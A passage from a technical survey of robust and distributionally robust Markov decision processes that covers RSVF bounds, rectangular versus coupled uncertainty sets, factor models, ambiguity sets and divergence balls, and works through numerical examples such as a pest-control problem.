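5. Compute g for v̂ as well. If every ball contains a distribution whose average of v̂ is no higher than this g, stop and report the robust value as y. Otherwise add v̂ to the list and return to step 2.

In the three-state example, suppose the list contains the value functions (0, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 0), whose quantiles are about 0.22 and 0.44. The smallest ball that satisfies both has a radius of about 0.33, roughly half that of the credible region. Its worst-case averages equal the two quantiles, while the credible region gives 0.15 and 0.23. The smaller ball contains neither the true distribution nor the posterior mean. It doesn't have to, because it only needs to produce worst cases that are low enough for these two value functions. In slides on the method, Russel and Petrik continue the example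 with a third value function, (3, 1, 0), before the procedure stops.

### Why the bound is valid when RSVF stops

Given the data, v̂ and the balls are fixed, and only the true model is uncertain. By the stopping test, each ball contains a distribution whose average of v̂ is at most g, so the worst average over the ball is also at most g. The true average is at least g with probability 1 − δ/(SA). By the union bound, the worst average is therefore no higher than the true average simultaneously for all state-action pairs with probability at least 1 − δ.

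This is the condition mentioned earlier under which a robust value is a valid lower bound even if the true model lies outside the set. To see why, let d be the largest amount by which v̂ exceeds the policy's true value in any state. In the state where this happens, v̂ equals the reward plus γ times the worst average of v̂, which by this condition is at most the true average of v̂. The true value equals the same reward plus γ times the true average of the true values. So d is at most γ times an average of excesses, none of which is larger than d. Hence d ≤ γd. Since γ is below 1, d cannot be positive, so the robust value is at most the true return.

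The argument uses the inequality only for the action that the policy takes in each state. The pest problem has 51 such state-action pairs, but RSVF divides δ among all 255.

The theorem applies only if the algorithm stops, which is not guaranteed. Each new value function can enlarge the balls, which changes the robust values and may produce another value function that fails the test. Petrik and Russell's implementation switches to credible regions after 100 rounds. Because the robust values never rise from one round to the next, Russel and Petrik had suggested giving up as soon as the result is more cautious than that of the credible regions. Either rule leaves the user with a valid bound.

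The theorem also does not ensure that y is useful. The return from earning the lowest possible reward forever is a valid but useless guarantee for every policy. Ideally, one would optimise the percentile criterion, but that problem is NP-hard. Lobo and colleagues showed in 2024 that credible regions can miss the best policy under this criterion, even after one optimises the regions.

### Smaller sets without a prior

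RSVF offers no frequentist guarantee, because its proof treats v̂ as fixed. Frequentist sets can also be made smaller, but the user may then lose the bound. Wang and Zou (2023), in *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyse one frequentist set that keeps the bound and a smaller one that may not. They ask how much data a robust method needs before its policy's return is within ε of a chosen comparison policy's return.

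Their larger set is an L1 ball around the observed frequencies that contains the true model with probability 1 − δ, so its robust value is a valid y. It requires data proportional to S²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). The alternative set uses the chi-square divergence, with a radius chosen to control errors in values rather than in probabilities. It requires data proportional to S/((1 − γ)³ε²), which matches the best possible rate once the dataset is large enough. For 51 states and γ = 0.9, the L1 set requires 510 times as much data, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

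However, the chi-square set need not contain the true model, and Wang and Zou acknowledge that its robust value may not be a conservative estimate. Their theorem guarantees a policy nearly as good as the comparison policy, but it does not give a number y that the policy will earn. That may be enough for someone who only has to choose a policy, but not for someone who has to sign a statement about its return. Also, the inequality they use to show that the chi-square set is the smaller one works only for problems with more than about 190 states.

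### How often the bounds fail in experiments

The simulations by Petrik and Russell mentioned earlier show how often each kind of bound fails, which they call the rate of safety violations.

The simplest test has one state, one action and five next states with known values of 1 to 5. It uses a uniform prior and 200 simulated datasets for each sample size. The test on RiverSwim, a small standard reinforcement learning problem, also uses a uniform prior and has 100 repetitions. The last test models a growing population with 20 levels, where a manager decides at each step whether to pay for a treatment that slows the growth. This test uses an informative prior and a confidence of 90%.

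| Test | Permitted failures | Hoeffding | Credible region | RSVF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, five next states | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| RiverSwim | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Population model | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The user asked for a bound that may fail one time in twenty, so a bound that never fails is lower than it had to be. If the bound y is below what the existing policy earns, the user may keep that policy even though the new one is better. The 0% failure rates are unlikely to be luck, because if a method really failed 5% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 1 in 25,000 in 200 datasets and about 0.6% in 100 repetitions.

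The one-step test rules out most other explanations. It has a single state and action, so δ does not need to be divided, and the next-state values are known. The credible region's 0% failure rate can therefore only come from protecting value functions that play no part in the problem. RSVF ran for a single round with the known values and failed at exactly the allowed rate.

The Hoeffding sets did not fail either, even though Petrik and Russell made them smaller than the formula requires by treating any transition missing from the log as impossible. This shortcut is risky outside an experiment because an outcome with a probability of 10% is absent from about a third of logs with ten observations.

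A frequentist bound has to hold for every true model, so a violation rate of 0% on one problem does not exclude a higher rate on another. A Bayesian bound holds with 95% probability on average over true models drawn from the prior, so its violation rate for one particular model may be above or below 5%. Violation rates also cannot rank methods that never fail, so Petrik and Russell measured the distance between each bound and the best return achievable in the true model. On RiverSwim, credible regions gave bounds only slightly closer to that return than Hoeffding sets did, as expected when the prior contains little information, while RSVF's bounds were clearly closer than both. In the population model, credible regions did benefit from the prior. For an earlier version of that test, Russel and Petrik reported that RSVF's bounds were tighter still, by almost a factor of two.

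RSVF's 0% on the two full problems means that it, too, is more cautious than the user asked. Part of the reason is that the proof requires the inequality to hold in every state. The return can easily exceed y even when the inequality fails in one state, because there is usually a margin in the others. Russel and Petrik attribute the excess caution to the union bound over states, the approximate construction of the individual balls, and rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose the worst distribution in every state at once.

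## Worst cases that cannot occur together: the cost of treating states independently

An uncertainty set of the right size can still give a robust value far below any expected return the policy could have. One reason is rectangularity, the assumption that the worst transitions can be chosen separately in each state. Suppose a project has two stages. The first succeeds with an unknown probability θ, the second succeeds with probability 1 − θ, and each success gives a reward of 1. Without discounting, the expected return is θ + (1 − θ) = 1 for every θ.

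Robust value iteration needs a rectangular uncertainty set, so each stage gets its own θ between 0 and 1. The worst case is then θ = 0 in the first stage and θ = 1 in the second, which gives a robust value of 0, even though no single θ makes both stages fail. If there were a safe alternative that paid 0.1, a robust method would take it and give up 0.9.

The size of the set does not cause the problem, since θ certainly lies between 0 and 1. More data would still help. If we knew that θ was between 0.4 and 0.6, nature could lower each stage only to 0.4, and the robust value would be 0.8.

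Whether 0 is too cautious depends on whether θ can change between the stages. If it can, both may fail, and 0 is the correct worst case. Grand-Clément proves this in general. If nature may pick a new model from the set at every step, after seeing the current state but not the action, the worst return of a stationary policy equals its worst return over the smallest s-rectangular set containing the original. The excess caution therefore arises under static uncertainty, where one unknown model holds throughout.

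Unrelated parameters cause a similar problem. If the 255 estimated distributions in the pest problem had independent errors, they would almost never all be at their worst together, but a rectangular set includes that case.

### Why coupled sets are hard to solve

A set is coupled if the model chosen in one state restricts the choices in another. The robust Bellman equation gives the right answer only if a single model in the set is the worst for every state at once. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call this property simultaneous solvability. Only rectangular sets have it for all rewards. The project lacks it because θ = 0 is worst for the first stage and θ = 1 is worst for the second.

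Without the Bellman equation, even finding the worst return of a fixed policy is NP-hard in general, by the Hamiltonian cycle argument. With a short list of models, we can find it easily by computing the policy's return in each one. Choosing the policy is still hard, and Grand-Clément notes that even with just two given models, maximising the lower of the two returns is NP-hard. The grower can therefore quickly find a given policy's worst return over the 100 sampled models, with every link between states intact, but no known method efficiently finds the policy with the highest worst return.

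The best policy may also need memory, because what happens in one state gives information about the others. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a process has two states and at each step moves to the first state with an unknown probability p, whatever the current state and action. The agent bets each time on staying or on moving. A bet on staying earns 0 if right and −1 if wrong, while a bet on moving earns 1 or −1. The best stationary policy bets on staying with probability 2/3, which loses 1/3 per step on average for every p. With γ = 0.9, its return is −3.33. A better policy bets this way for two steps and then bets as if the state reached after the first step were the more likely one. Its worst return is −2.66.

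For s-rectangular sets, convexity was enough to make some stationary policy optimal. Here the set is convex, since p can take any value from 0 to 1, but the best policy still depends on the history. With coupled sets, the best action in a state can also depend on where else the process might have started. Grand-Clément gives a case where the agent should always take the first action in a certain state if the process is certain to start there, but should choose randomly between two actions if the process was equally likely to start there or in another state.

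### A budget of deviations

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, keep a separate uncertainty set for each state but allow at most D states to deviate from the nominal model. Setting D = 0 gives the nominal problem, and setting D to the number of states gives the rectangular robust problem.

Probability theory can suggest a value for D. Suppose states deviate independently, let m be the sum of their probabilities of deviating, and write L for log(1/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of deviating states is then at most

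m + (L/3) · (1 + √(1 + 18m/L)).

If each of the 51 pest levels deviated with probability 0.1, m would be 5.1, and for δ = 0.05 the formula gives 11.7, so a budget of 11 states would be enough. An exact binomial calculation lowers the budget to 9.

The problem's difficulty depends on when nature chooses the deviating states. If it chooses them in advance, finding the best policy is NP-hard, even when each state's uncertainty set is only a line segment between two points. The problem becomes tractable if only the rewards are uncertain.

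In the second version, nature decides during the run, D limits the number of steps with a deviation, and the agent learns of each deviation just after it happens. The remaining budget d then becomes part of the state, and backward induction from the last step solves the problem:

v(s, d) = max over a of min{ N(s, a, d), W(s, a, d − 1) }.

Here N is the reward plus the expected next value under the nominal transitions, with d deviations left. W is the lowest such sum over the state's uncertainty set, with d − 1 deviations left. When d is 0, only N remains. This version is more cautious than the first, because nature can wait to see which state the process reaches before using a deviation.

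Mannor and colleagues tested the second version on a simulated shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. Demand averages 10 customers a day, but on random rush days 20 arrive at once. They ran 100,000 simulations for each of three rush probabilities. Policies with a suitable budget, such as the expected number of rushes, earned about as much as the optimal policy when the rush probability is known. Policies with budgets of 0 and 100 both did worse. The simulation met the method's assumptions exactly, since rushes were rare, independent and easy to recognise.

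A budget on the number of deviating states suits storms and market crashes, two of Mannor and colleagues' own examples, better than it suits errors in an estimated model. Almost every estimated distribution is slightly wrong, so nearly all states would count as deviating. Mannor and colleagues also have a version in which a small deviation uses only part of a unit of budget, but its probability guarantee assumes that deviations at different steps are independent. If one unknown model holds throughout, the same error returns on every visit to a state. An error in the pests' growth rate would also affect all 51 levels at once.

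A budget also cannot express the link between the stages of the two-stage project. With a nominal θ of 0.5 and a budget of one deviation, only one stage can take its worst value, so the worst return is 0.5. But if the true θ is not 0.5, both stages differ from the nominal model, and the true model lies outside the uncertainty set. A budget of two deviations includes the true model, but the worst return is then 0 again.

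The same authors generalised the idea in 2016 to k-rectangular sets, which Grand-Clément describes. An uncertainty set is k-rectangular if, for any group of states the process has not yet visited, learning the transition probabilities of other states can leave at most k different sets of possible transition probabilities for that group. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, and a budget of D deviations gives k = D + 1. The solution method labels each state with the current set of possibilities, which multiplies the number of states by at most k.

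This captures the two-stage project if θ can take only a few values. With 11 possible values, k is 12, because the method needs one set for each value of θ and one for the time before anything is known. If θ can be any number between 0 and 1, no finite k is enough. The agent must also see the transition probabilities after each step, whereas in practice it sees only whether the first stage succeeded. The method has a finite horizon and allows at most one visit to each state, and Grand-Clément sees no clear way to extend it to infinite horizons.

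Another way to limit nature is to cap the total size of all deviations. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study coupled sets bounded by an Lp norm (a distance such as L1 or L2). They show that such a set is a union of infinitely many sa-rectangular sets, which we can picture as the ways to divide the total among states and actions. This structure lets them avoid the hardness of the general problem and develop what they describe as the first algorithms for evaluating a policy on non-rectangular sets. In their experiments, these algorithms did much better than brute force.

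A cap on the total deviation across states excludes models in which every state is at its worst, which is useful when errors are unrelated. It does not help with the two-stage project. The impossible pair of success probabilities (0, 0) is as far from the nominal pair (0.5, 0.5) as the possible pair (0, 1) is, so any cap loose enough to allow every θ also allows both stages to fail.

### Factor models

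In many problems, the same few unknowns drive the transitions everywhere. A factor model writes each transition distribution as a mixture of r shared distributions w₁, …, wᵣ, called factors:

P(s, a, s′) = Σ uᵢ(s, a) wᵢ(s′), summing over i = 1, …, r.

The weights uᵢ(s, a) are known. We can think of the environment as first drawing a hidden type i with these weights and then drawing the next state from wᵢ. The set is r-rectangular if nature can choose each factor wᵢ separately from its own set. A change in one factor affects every state that uses it.

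Goh and colleagues used such sets to compare screening guidelines for colorectal cancer. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, showed that if rewards depend only on the current state and action, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal, and they showed how to compute it. In their two numerical examples, this policy had a better worst case and a better nominal return than the robust policy for an s-rectangular set, and they concluded that factor models are less conservative.

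However, the coupling cannot be the source of this advantage. When rewards do not depend on the next state, a factor affects the return only through the average value of the next state, Σ wᵢ(s′) v(s′). The same wᵢ minimizes this average for every state and action, so the worst cases can occur together despite the coupling. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that every stationary policy then has the same worst return over the r-rectangular set as over the smallest sa-rectangular set containing it. The gain in the 2018 examples must have come from comparing the factor set with an s-rectangular set that allowed different transitions in individual states.

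Coupling does matter when rewards depend on the next state. Suppose a process starts in one of two states with equal probability, makes one move and ends. From either state, it moves to G with probability θ and to B otherwise. The reward is 1 for moving from the first state to G or from the second to B, and 0 otherwise. The expected return is 0.5 for every θ, but a rectangular set would again allow an expected return of 0.

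With such rewards, the problem is hard again, even for a single factor. In a proof that Grand-Clément credits ChatGPT with finding, nature chooses a distribution over the points of a network, and each next state is drawn independently from it. The agent earns 1 whenever two successive points are not linked, which includes drawing the same point twice. Nature minimizes the return by spreading the draws evenly over the largest group of points that are all linked to one another. The worst return therefore gives the size of that group, which is NP-hard to compute.

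A factor model is therefore unlikely to raise y without making the problem harder to solve. The ordinary robust Bellman equation can fail for an r-rectangular set if the coupling would raise y, and the coupling leaves y unchanged whenever the equation works.

### What the worst model leaves out

The max-min objective has a second weakness, which would remain even if we could solve every coupled set. It scores a policy only by its return in that policy's worst model, so two policies with the same worst return count as equally good even if one is better in every other model. Maximising it can therefore yield a Pareto-dominated policy, meaning that another policy does at least as well in every model and better in at least one. Iancu and Trichakis examined this problem for robust optimisation in general.

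Grand-Clément gives an example with two models. In model 1, only the first action succeeds, and an immediate success is worth 1. In model 2, only the second action succeeds, and an immediate success is worth 4. After a failure the agent can try again, but each step of delay halves the value because γ = 0.5.

| Order of actions | Model 1 | Model 2 | Worst return | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
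| First, first, second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First, second | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Second, first | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 |

No policy earns more than 1 in model 1, so the policies in the first two rows are both max-min optimal. A solver could return either, although the first wastes a step in model 2. The third policy is not dominated, but no max-min method would choose it, however likely model 2 is.

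Grand-Clément proves that no policy can beat a max-min policy in every model, and that at least one max-min policy is undominated. We can find one by choosing the max-min policy with the highest mean return. This doesn't lower the worst-case return, but with uncertain transitions the second optimisation can also be NP-hard.

Breaking ties does not help when the worst returns differ slightly. Suppose the grower's sets contain every distribution, as Hoeffding sets do for pairs with fewer than 22 observations. In the worst case, the field then moves to the worst pest level whatever the grower sprays. If the reward depends only on the current pest level and the cost of the pesticide, the max-min policy is never to spray, because this saves the cost. This is true even if spraying would be far better in nearly every plausible model.

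### The case for keeping rectangular sets

Despite these costs, rectangular sets have a strong practical case, because they allow fast computation and simple policies.

Enlarging a coupled set until it is rectangular also keeps the return guarantee, because the larger set contains every model in the original. Linking states incorrectly can break the guarantee. If the grower allows only nine of the 51 pest levels to deviate but a wrong growth rate affects all 51, the true model lies outside the set, and y may be too high.

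One can also choose a policy using a rectangular set and then evaluate it with the coupling restored. For the two-stage project, every sampled θ gives a return of 1, so the evaluation corrects the robust value of 0. But this corrects the values only of policies that someone evaluates. If the rectangular calculation has already led to the safe alternative, which returns 0.1, evaluating that choice will confirm 0.1 without showing that the project would have returned 1.

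## Optimising against the worst distribution over models

An uncertainty set specifies which models are possible but not how likely they are. Often we know something about their likelihood but not the whole distribution. For example, we may be confident that the model is close to our estimate. Xu and Mannor proposed a criterion for this case in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010; journal version 2012).

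They treat the model as random. Its distribution μ is unknown, but it belongs to an ambiguity set 𝒞, which contains every distribution over models that fits what we know. The aim is to find

max over π of [ min over μ in 𝒞 of the mean return of π when models follow μ ].

If we know only that the model lies in a set 𝒫, nature can put all the probability on the worst member, and the problem is an ordinary robust one. If 𝒞 contains a single distribution, nature has no choice and the criterion is a plain average. (Many later papers use "distributionally robust" for a ball around the nominal model, which is an uncertainty set in the terms used here.)

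*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) cites the Ellsberg paradox as empirical support for worst-case criteria. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single guess at the number of black balls explains both preferences. Both make sense if people value each bet under the proportions that are worst for it. This is evidence about how people choose, but it doesn't show that they should choose that way.

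### Nested sets

Xu and Mannor describe the available information by nested sets O₁ ⊆ O₂ ⊆ … ⊆ Oₙ. The model lies in Oᵢ with probability at least αᵢ, and αₙ = 1. For example, the sets could be a 50% region, a 90% region and the set of all models.

Take a single state and action with its own nested sets, and let u(s′) again be the value of landing in s′. At least α₁ of the probability has to lie in O₁, so nature places exactly that much on the distribution in O₁ with the lowest average of u. It places a further α₂ − α₁ on the worst distribution in O₂, and so on outwards. With α₀ = 0, the worst mean is

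Σ (αᵢ − αᵢ₋₁) · [ min over p in Oᵢ of Σ p(s′) u(s′) ], summing over i = 1, …, n.

In the earlier example with three next states, the worst average was 4.4 for an L1 ball of radius 0.4, 3.0 for radius 0.8, and 1.0 when every distribution was allowed. If the smaller ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 0.5 and the larger one with probability at least 0.9, the worst mean is 0.5 × 4.4 + 0.4 × 3.0 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 3.5. An ordinary robust method would give 3.0 with the larger ball and 1.0 with all distributions.

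### Why only the mean model matters

This formula covers one step. To extend it to whole policies, Grand-Clément uses two assumptions that are standard in this literature:

- Nature draws a new model at every step, independently of the earlier draws, and the agent never sees the draw itself.
- Nature chooses a distribution separately for each state, and the draws for different states are independent.

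Suppose nature draws P₀ for the first step and P₁ for the second. Given the actions, a run from s₀ through s₁ to s₂ has probability P₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) · P₁(s₁, a₁, s₂). Because the two draws are independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages, P̄(s₀, a₀, s₁) · P̄(s₁, a₁, s₂), where P̄ is the mean model under μ. The same argument works for runs of any length. Every run therefore has the same probability as in an ordinary MDP with the fixed model P̄, so the mean return of π is ρ(π, P̄).

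A coin toss decides whether each day is good or bad, and a machine survives with probability 1 on good days and 0.8 on bad days. This machine behaves exactly like one that always survives with probability 0.9, so its realised return has the same distribution.

Nature's choice of μ now matters only through its mean. Let 𝒫̄ be the set of mean models that the distributions in 𝒞 can produce. Then the distributionally robust problem is

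max over π of [ min over P̄ in 𝒫̄ of ρ(π, P̄) ],

which is an ordinary robust MDP. By the second assumption, 𝒫̄ is s-rectangular. It is also convex if 𝒞 allows mixtures, because the mean of a mixture of two distributions is the same mixture of their means. If 𝒫̄ is closed as well, the earlier algorithms apply, and some stationary policy is optimal. Grand-Clément proves that the optimal value is the same whether nature has to keep one distribution throughout or may switch to another at every step.

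Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, also cover finite problems where the process visits each state at most once. Nature can then draw the whole model at the start because no draw is used twice, and independence between states serves the same purpose as the fresh draws above.

The averaging also removes the need to divide δ among states and actions, as one must for an ordinary robust bound. If each of the 255 balls in the pest problem contains its distribution with probability 0.95, that probability enters the mean for the ball's own state and action. However, the result does not establish how likely all 255 balls are to contain their distributions at once.

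### Policies A and B with partly known probabilities

Suppose we know that p, the probability that policy A keeps earning, is at least 0.9 with probability at least 0.8, and that otherwise it could be anything. The worst distribution puts probability 0.8 on p = 0.9 and 0.2 on p = 0. The worst mean is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the value of policy A is

1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.72) = 1/0.352, or about 2.84.

Policy B returns 4 and wins, as it did under the ordinary robust criterion, but under Xu and Mannor's criterion better evidence can change the decision. Policy A wins once the worst mean of p exceeds 5/6, which happens when the probability that p is at least 0.9 rises above about 0.93. When that probability is 0.95, the value of A is 4.34.

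### When nature draws one model and keeps it

In the original example, p is drawn once and never changes. A then returns 5.26 when p = 0.9 and 1 when p = 0, so its worst mean return is 0.8 × 5.26 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.41, which is more than B's 4. With the same information and the same objective, we should now choose A.

The difference comes from using the same p repeatedly. Under the worst distribution, A is still earning after two steps with probability 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.648 if p stays the same, but 0.72² = 0.518 if p is redrawn at each step. When p is fixed, surviving the first step is evidence that p is high, which makes surviving the second more likely.

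The reduction can overestimate the worst-case expected return. Yu and Xu remark that the value for parameters that change between visits is a lower bound for the version in which they stay fixed. This is true if nature fixes a distribution and keeps drawing from it, but it can fail if nature draws a single model and keeps it. Suppose a fault gives a reward of −1 per step until it clears, it persists at each step with probability p, and the discount factor is 0.9. We know that p is at most 0.1 with probability at least 0.8, and otherwise it could be anything. The worst mean of p is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28, which gives a return of −1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.28), or −1.34. With one fixed draw, the worst mean return is 0.8 × (−1.10) + 0.2 × (−10) = −2.88, so the expected loss is more than twice as large.

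Yu and Xu first use "stationary" for parameters that stay fixed, and later for a distribution that stays fixed while the parameters keep changing, so the difference is easy to miss. Their infinite-horizon theorem concerns the second case.

Grand-Clément notes that when the model is drawn once and then stays fixed, finding the policy with the highest mean return is intractable in general, even if we know the distribution exactly and it has only two possible models. Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton (2021), in *Policy Based Branch and Bound*, solve such problems with several models by searching through policies and discarding whole groups at a time. In tests that included deciding when to repair a machine and when to start HIV treatment, their method did better than integer programming on the larger problems, though integer programming may be good enough for small ones.

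The nested sets can be built from a log, and Xu and Mannor motivate their formulation partly by the many methods available for estimating confidence regions. But a posterior normally describes one fixed, unknown model, so a 90% credible region has a 90% probability of containing that model. Using that region in the reduction treats uncertainty about a fixed model as if the model changed daily. The reduction better suits an environment that does vary, such as a shop where the weather changes the pattern of demand each day.

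The second assumption can also fail. In the two-stage project, the success probabilities were θ and 1 − θ, so the expected return was always 1. Suppose θ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 with probability at least 0.8. Choosing the worst distribution for each stage separately lowers each mean success probability to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so the reported value is 0.64. This is closer to the true value than the 0 given by an ordinary robust method that allows every θ, but it is still too low because no single distribution of θ can lower both means at once.

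### Other ways to describe the distribution

Nested sets suit a distribution with one peak. Yu and Xu also allow sets that do not overlap, upper as well as lower limits on each set's probability, and linear constraints on expectations. They compared nested sets with this more general description on a maze where some squares could send the agent back to the start. The probability of being sent back was close to 0.1 in a fraction 1 − λ of cases and close to 0.2 in the rest.

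The reduction makes it possible to work out what each method assumed. For λ = 0.5, the mean probabilities are:

| Method | Information used | Mean probability of being sent back |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Ignores the risk | 0 |
| Robust | At most 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Nested sets | 0.09 to 0.11 in half of cases, otherwise at most 0.3 | 0.205 |
| Separate sets | 0.09 to 0.11 in half of cases, 0.2 in the other half | 0.155 |
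| Truth | | 0.15 |

The method with separate sets reached the exit fastest for almost every λ. Judging by the table, this is probably because the extra information brought its worst mean close to the true mean.

Some information about the distribution does not affect the chosen policy. One of Yu and Xu's examples combines constraints on the mean reward with an upper limit on the variance. A distribution with all its probability at the mean has zero variance and satisfies any such limit, so nature can reach the same means with or without it. A limit on the average distance from a stated value can affect the policy, because it also keeps the mean within that distance of the value.

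Later work defines ambiguity sets in other ways. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) combines generalised moments with statistical distances. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs* (2020) uses the Wasserstein distance, with the aim of avoiding the conservative policies that result when a robust method ignores distributional information.

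The type 1 Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Suppose the grower starts from the distribution that weights the 100 sampled models equally and, in each state, allows every distribution within a Wasserstein distance α of it. Nature can then shift the samples in any way that keeps the average shift at most α. Grand-Clément shows that the mean models in 𝒫̄ are exactly the averages of samples shifted in this way.

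If we measure shifts by L1 distance, summed over the actions in a state, this set is an ordinary L1 ball of radius α around the mean of the samples, with the total deviation shared among the actions. The mean can't move further than the samples move on average, so every model in the set lies within α of the original mean. Nature can also reach every model within that distance, by lowering an outcome's probability only in samples where it is above zero. Ho and colleagues developed their fast algorithms for this kind of s-rectangular set. The grower could keep only the mean of the 100 samples and get the same policy.

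For policy A, let the distance between two models be the difference in p, and let α = 0.1. In the even case, half the probability is on p = 1 and half on p = 0. The mean of p is 0.5, the worst mean is 0.4, and the value of A is 1.56. The value is also 1.56 if p is known to be close to 0.5 and all the nominal probability is on p = 0.5. But with p fixed, A returns 10 or 1 under the first nominal distribution and always 1.82 under the second.

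The spread of the samples can matter a little in other versions. Under the type ∞ distance, no sample may move by more than α, and those at p = 0 can't move lower. The worst mean in the even case is then 0.45, and the value of A is 1.68.

### A worst-case mean is not a quantile

If the ambiguity set contains the true distribution and nature redraws the model as assumed, policy A's mean return, averaged over models, is at least 2.84. The calculation uses the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, but its result is a bound on an average, so it can't be restated as "at least 2.84 with probability 80%", or with any other probability.

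With p fixed, the same information supports a much higher bound at 80% confidence, because A returns at least 5.26 whenever p is at least 0.9. At 95% confidence, the best bound is 1, because p could be 0 with probability 0.2. Under the worst distribution, A returns either 5.26 or 1, so it never returns 2.84.

Now suppose instead that we knew p was at least 0.72. The worst mean would again be 0.72 and the reported value again 2.84, but A would return at least 2.84 in every possible model. An owner who can't tolerate a return of 1 would want to distinguish these two situations, but the criterion gives them the same score.

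Yu and Xu's machine-replacement test shows how easily a worst-case mean can be mistaken for protection against bad outcomes. Running an old machine through its last state cost 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 28, while repairing it cost a fairly predictable 130. The nominal policy never repaired, the robust policy repaired one step before the last state, and the distributionally robust policy repaired in the last state. Over 10,000 runs, the nominal policy had the lowest average cost and the robust policy the highest. Yu and Xu say the distributionally robust policy balances high mean reward and low variance well.

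However, that policy did not optimise variance. It was computed from the information that the cost of keeping the machine running lay in a band around 100 with probability at least 0.6, and otherwise within four standard deviations. This allows a mean cost of about 160, more than the cost of a repair. If the same data had fixed the mean at 100, the policy would have kept the machine running, even with the same spread of costs.

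For some ambiguity sets, the worst-case mean does measure a tail. CVaR is the lowest mean obtainable by reweighting the outcomes so that no probability is multiplied by more than 1/δ. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* establishes a general link of this kind, in which minimising the worst expected cost is the same as minimising a risk measure of the total cost. But the ambiguity there concerns the random disturbances within a run, so the tail is that of the realised cost. A return guarantee instead concerns the tail of expected returns across models.

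## Distributionally robust learning with a ball around the nominal model

Most recent papers use "distributionally robust reinforcement learning" to mean an ordinary robust problem, not Xu and Mannor's criterion. In this problem, each state-action pair has its own ball around the nominal distribution of the next state, and nature may choose any distribution in the ball. The uncertainty set is therefore sa-rectangular, so the robust Bellman equation applies.

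Here the ball usually allows for a difference between the environment that produced the data, often a simulator, and the one where the policy will run, whereas the balls built from confidence regions allowed for errors in an estimate. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) point out in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that a policy that works well in an idealised training environment may fail badly after small changes.

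### Four kinds of ball

For one state and action, let p̄ be the nominal distribution of the next state, p an alternative and σ the radius. There are four common ways to measure how far p is from p̄:

- Total variation is ½ Σ |p(s′) − p̄(s′)|, the total probability that nature moves. A ball of radius σ is therefore an L1 ball of radius 2σ.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is Σ p(s′) log( p(s′)/p̄(s′) ).
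- The chi-square divergence is Σ (p(s′) − p̄(s′))² / p̄(s′).
- The type 1 Wasserstein distance is the one defined earlier, except that probability now travels between next states instead of between models. The user defines the distance between states.

Lu, Chen and Si (2026) note in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that KL and chi-square balls can only reweight next states with positive nominal probability, while total-variation and Wasserstein balls can also give probability to other next states. Suppose policy A kept earning in all ten trials in a log, so the nominal probability p that it keeps earning is 1. Every KL or chi-square ball then contains only p = 1, however large its radius, and a robust method values A at 10. But p could easily be 0.9, since ten trials often miss a 10% risk, and A then returns only 5.26. A total-variation ball of radius 0.1 includes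 p = 0.9, so a robust method using it values A at 5.26.

A Wasserstein ball can limit the probability of implausible jumps between states. In the pest problem, the distance between two states could be the number of pest levels between them. With a radius of 0.5, nature could then raise the pests by one level with probability 0.5, or from the lowest level to the highest with probability 0.01. A total-variation ball of the same radius would allow the jump from lowest to highest with probability 0.5. In *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of distance as a way to build in knowledge of the task, and warn that a poor choice can make a method fail.

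### The radius decides which policy wins

Let the nominal p be 0.96, its mean in the rare case. Policy A's nominal return is then 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.96) = 7.35, compared with 4 for policy B. With a total-variation ball of radius σ, the worst-case p is 0.96 − σ. A's robust value is about 5.5 at a radius of 0.05 and about 3.2 at a radius of 0.2. A falls behind B once the worst-case p drops below 5/6, at a radius of about 0.127.

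| Ball around p = 0.96 | Value of A, radius 0.05 | Value of A, radius 0.2 | Radius at which B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 5.5 | 3.2 | 0.127 |
| KL | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.12 |
| Chi-square | 5.7 | 4.7 | 0.42 |
| Wasserstein, with a distance of 2 between earning and stopping | 6.3 | 4.4 | 0.25 |

At a radius of 0.2, the user would choose B with the first two balls and A with the last two, so a radius means little unless the type of ball is also specified.

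None of these radii implies a confidence level either. In the rare case, p is 1 with probability 0.96 and 0 otherwise. The total-variation ball of radius 0.05 covers p from 0.91 to 1, so the robust value of 5.5 happens to be a return guarantee at 96% confidence. Increasing the radius to 0.2 lowers the robust value to 3.2 but leaves the confidence at 96%. Suppose instead that p is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.9 with probability 0.4. The mean is still 0.96, so the ball and the robust value stay the same, but A returns at least 5.5 with probability only 0.6, because 0.9 lies outside the ball of radius 0.05.

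### The KL dual and learning from samples

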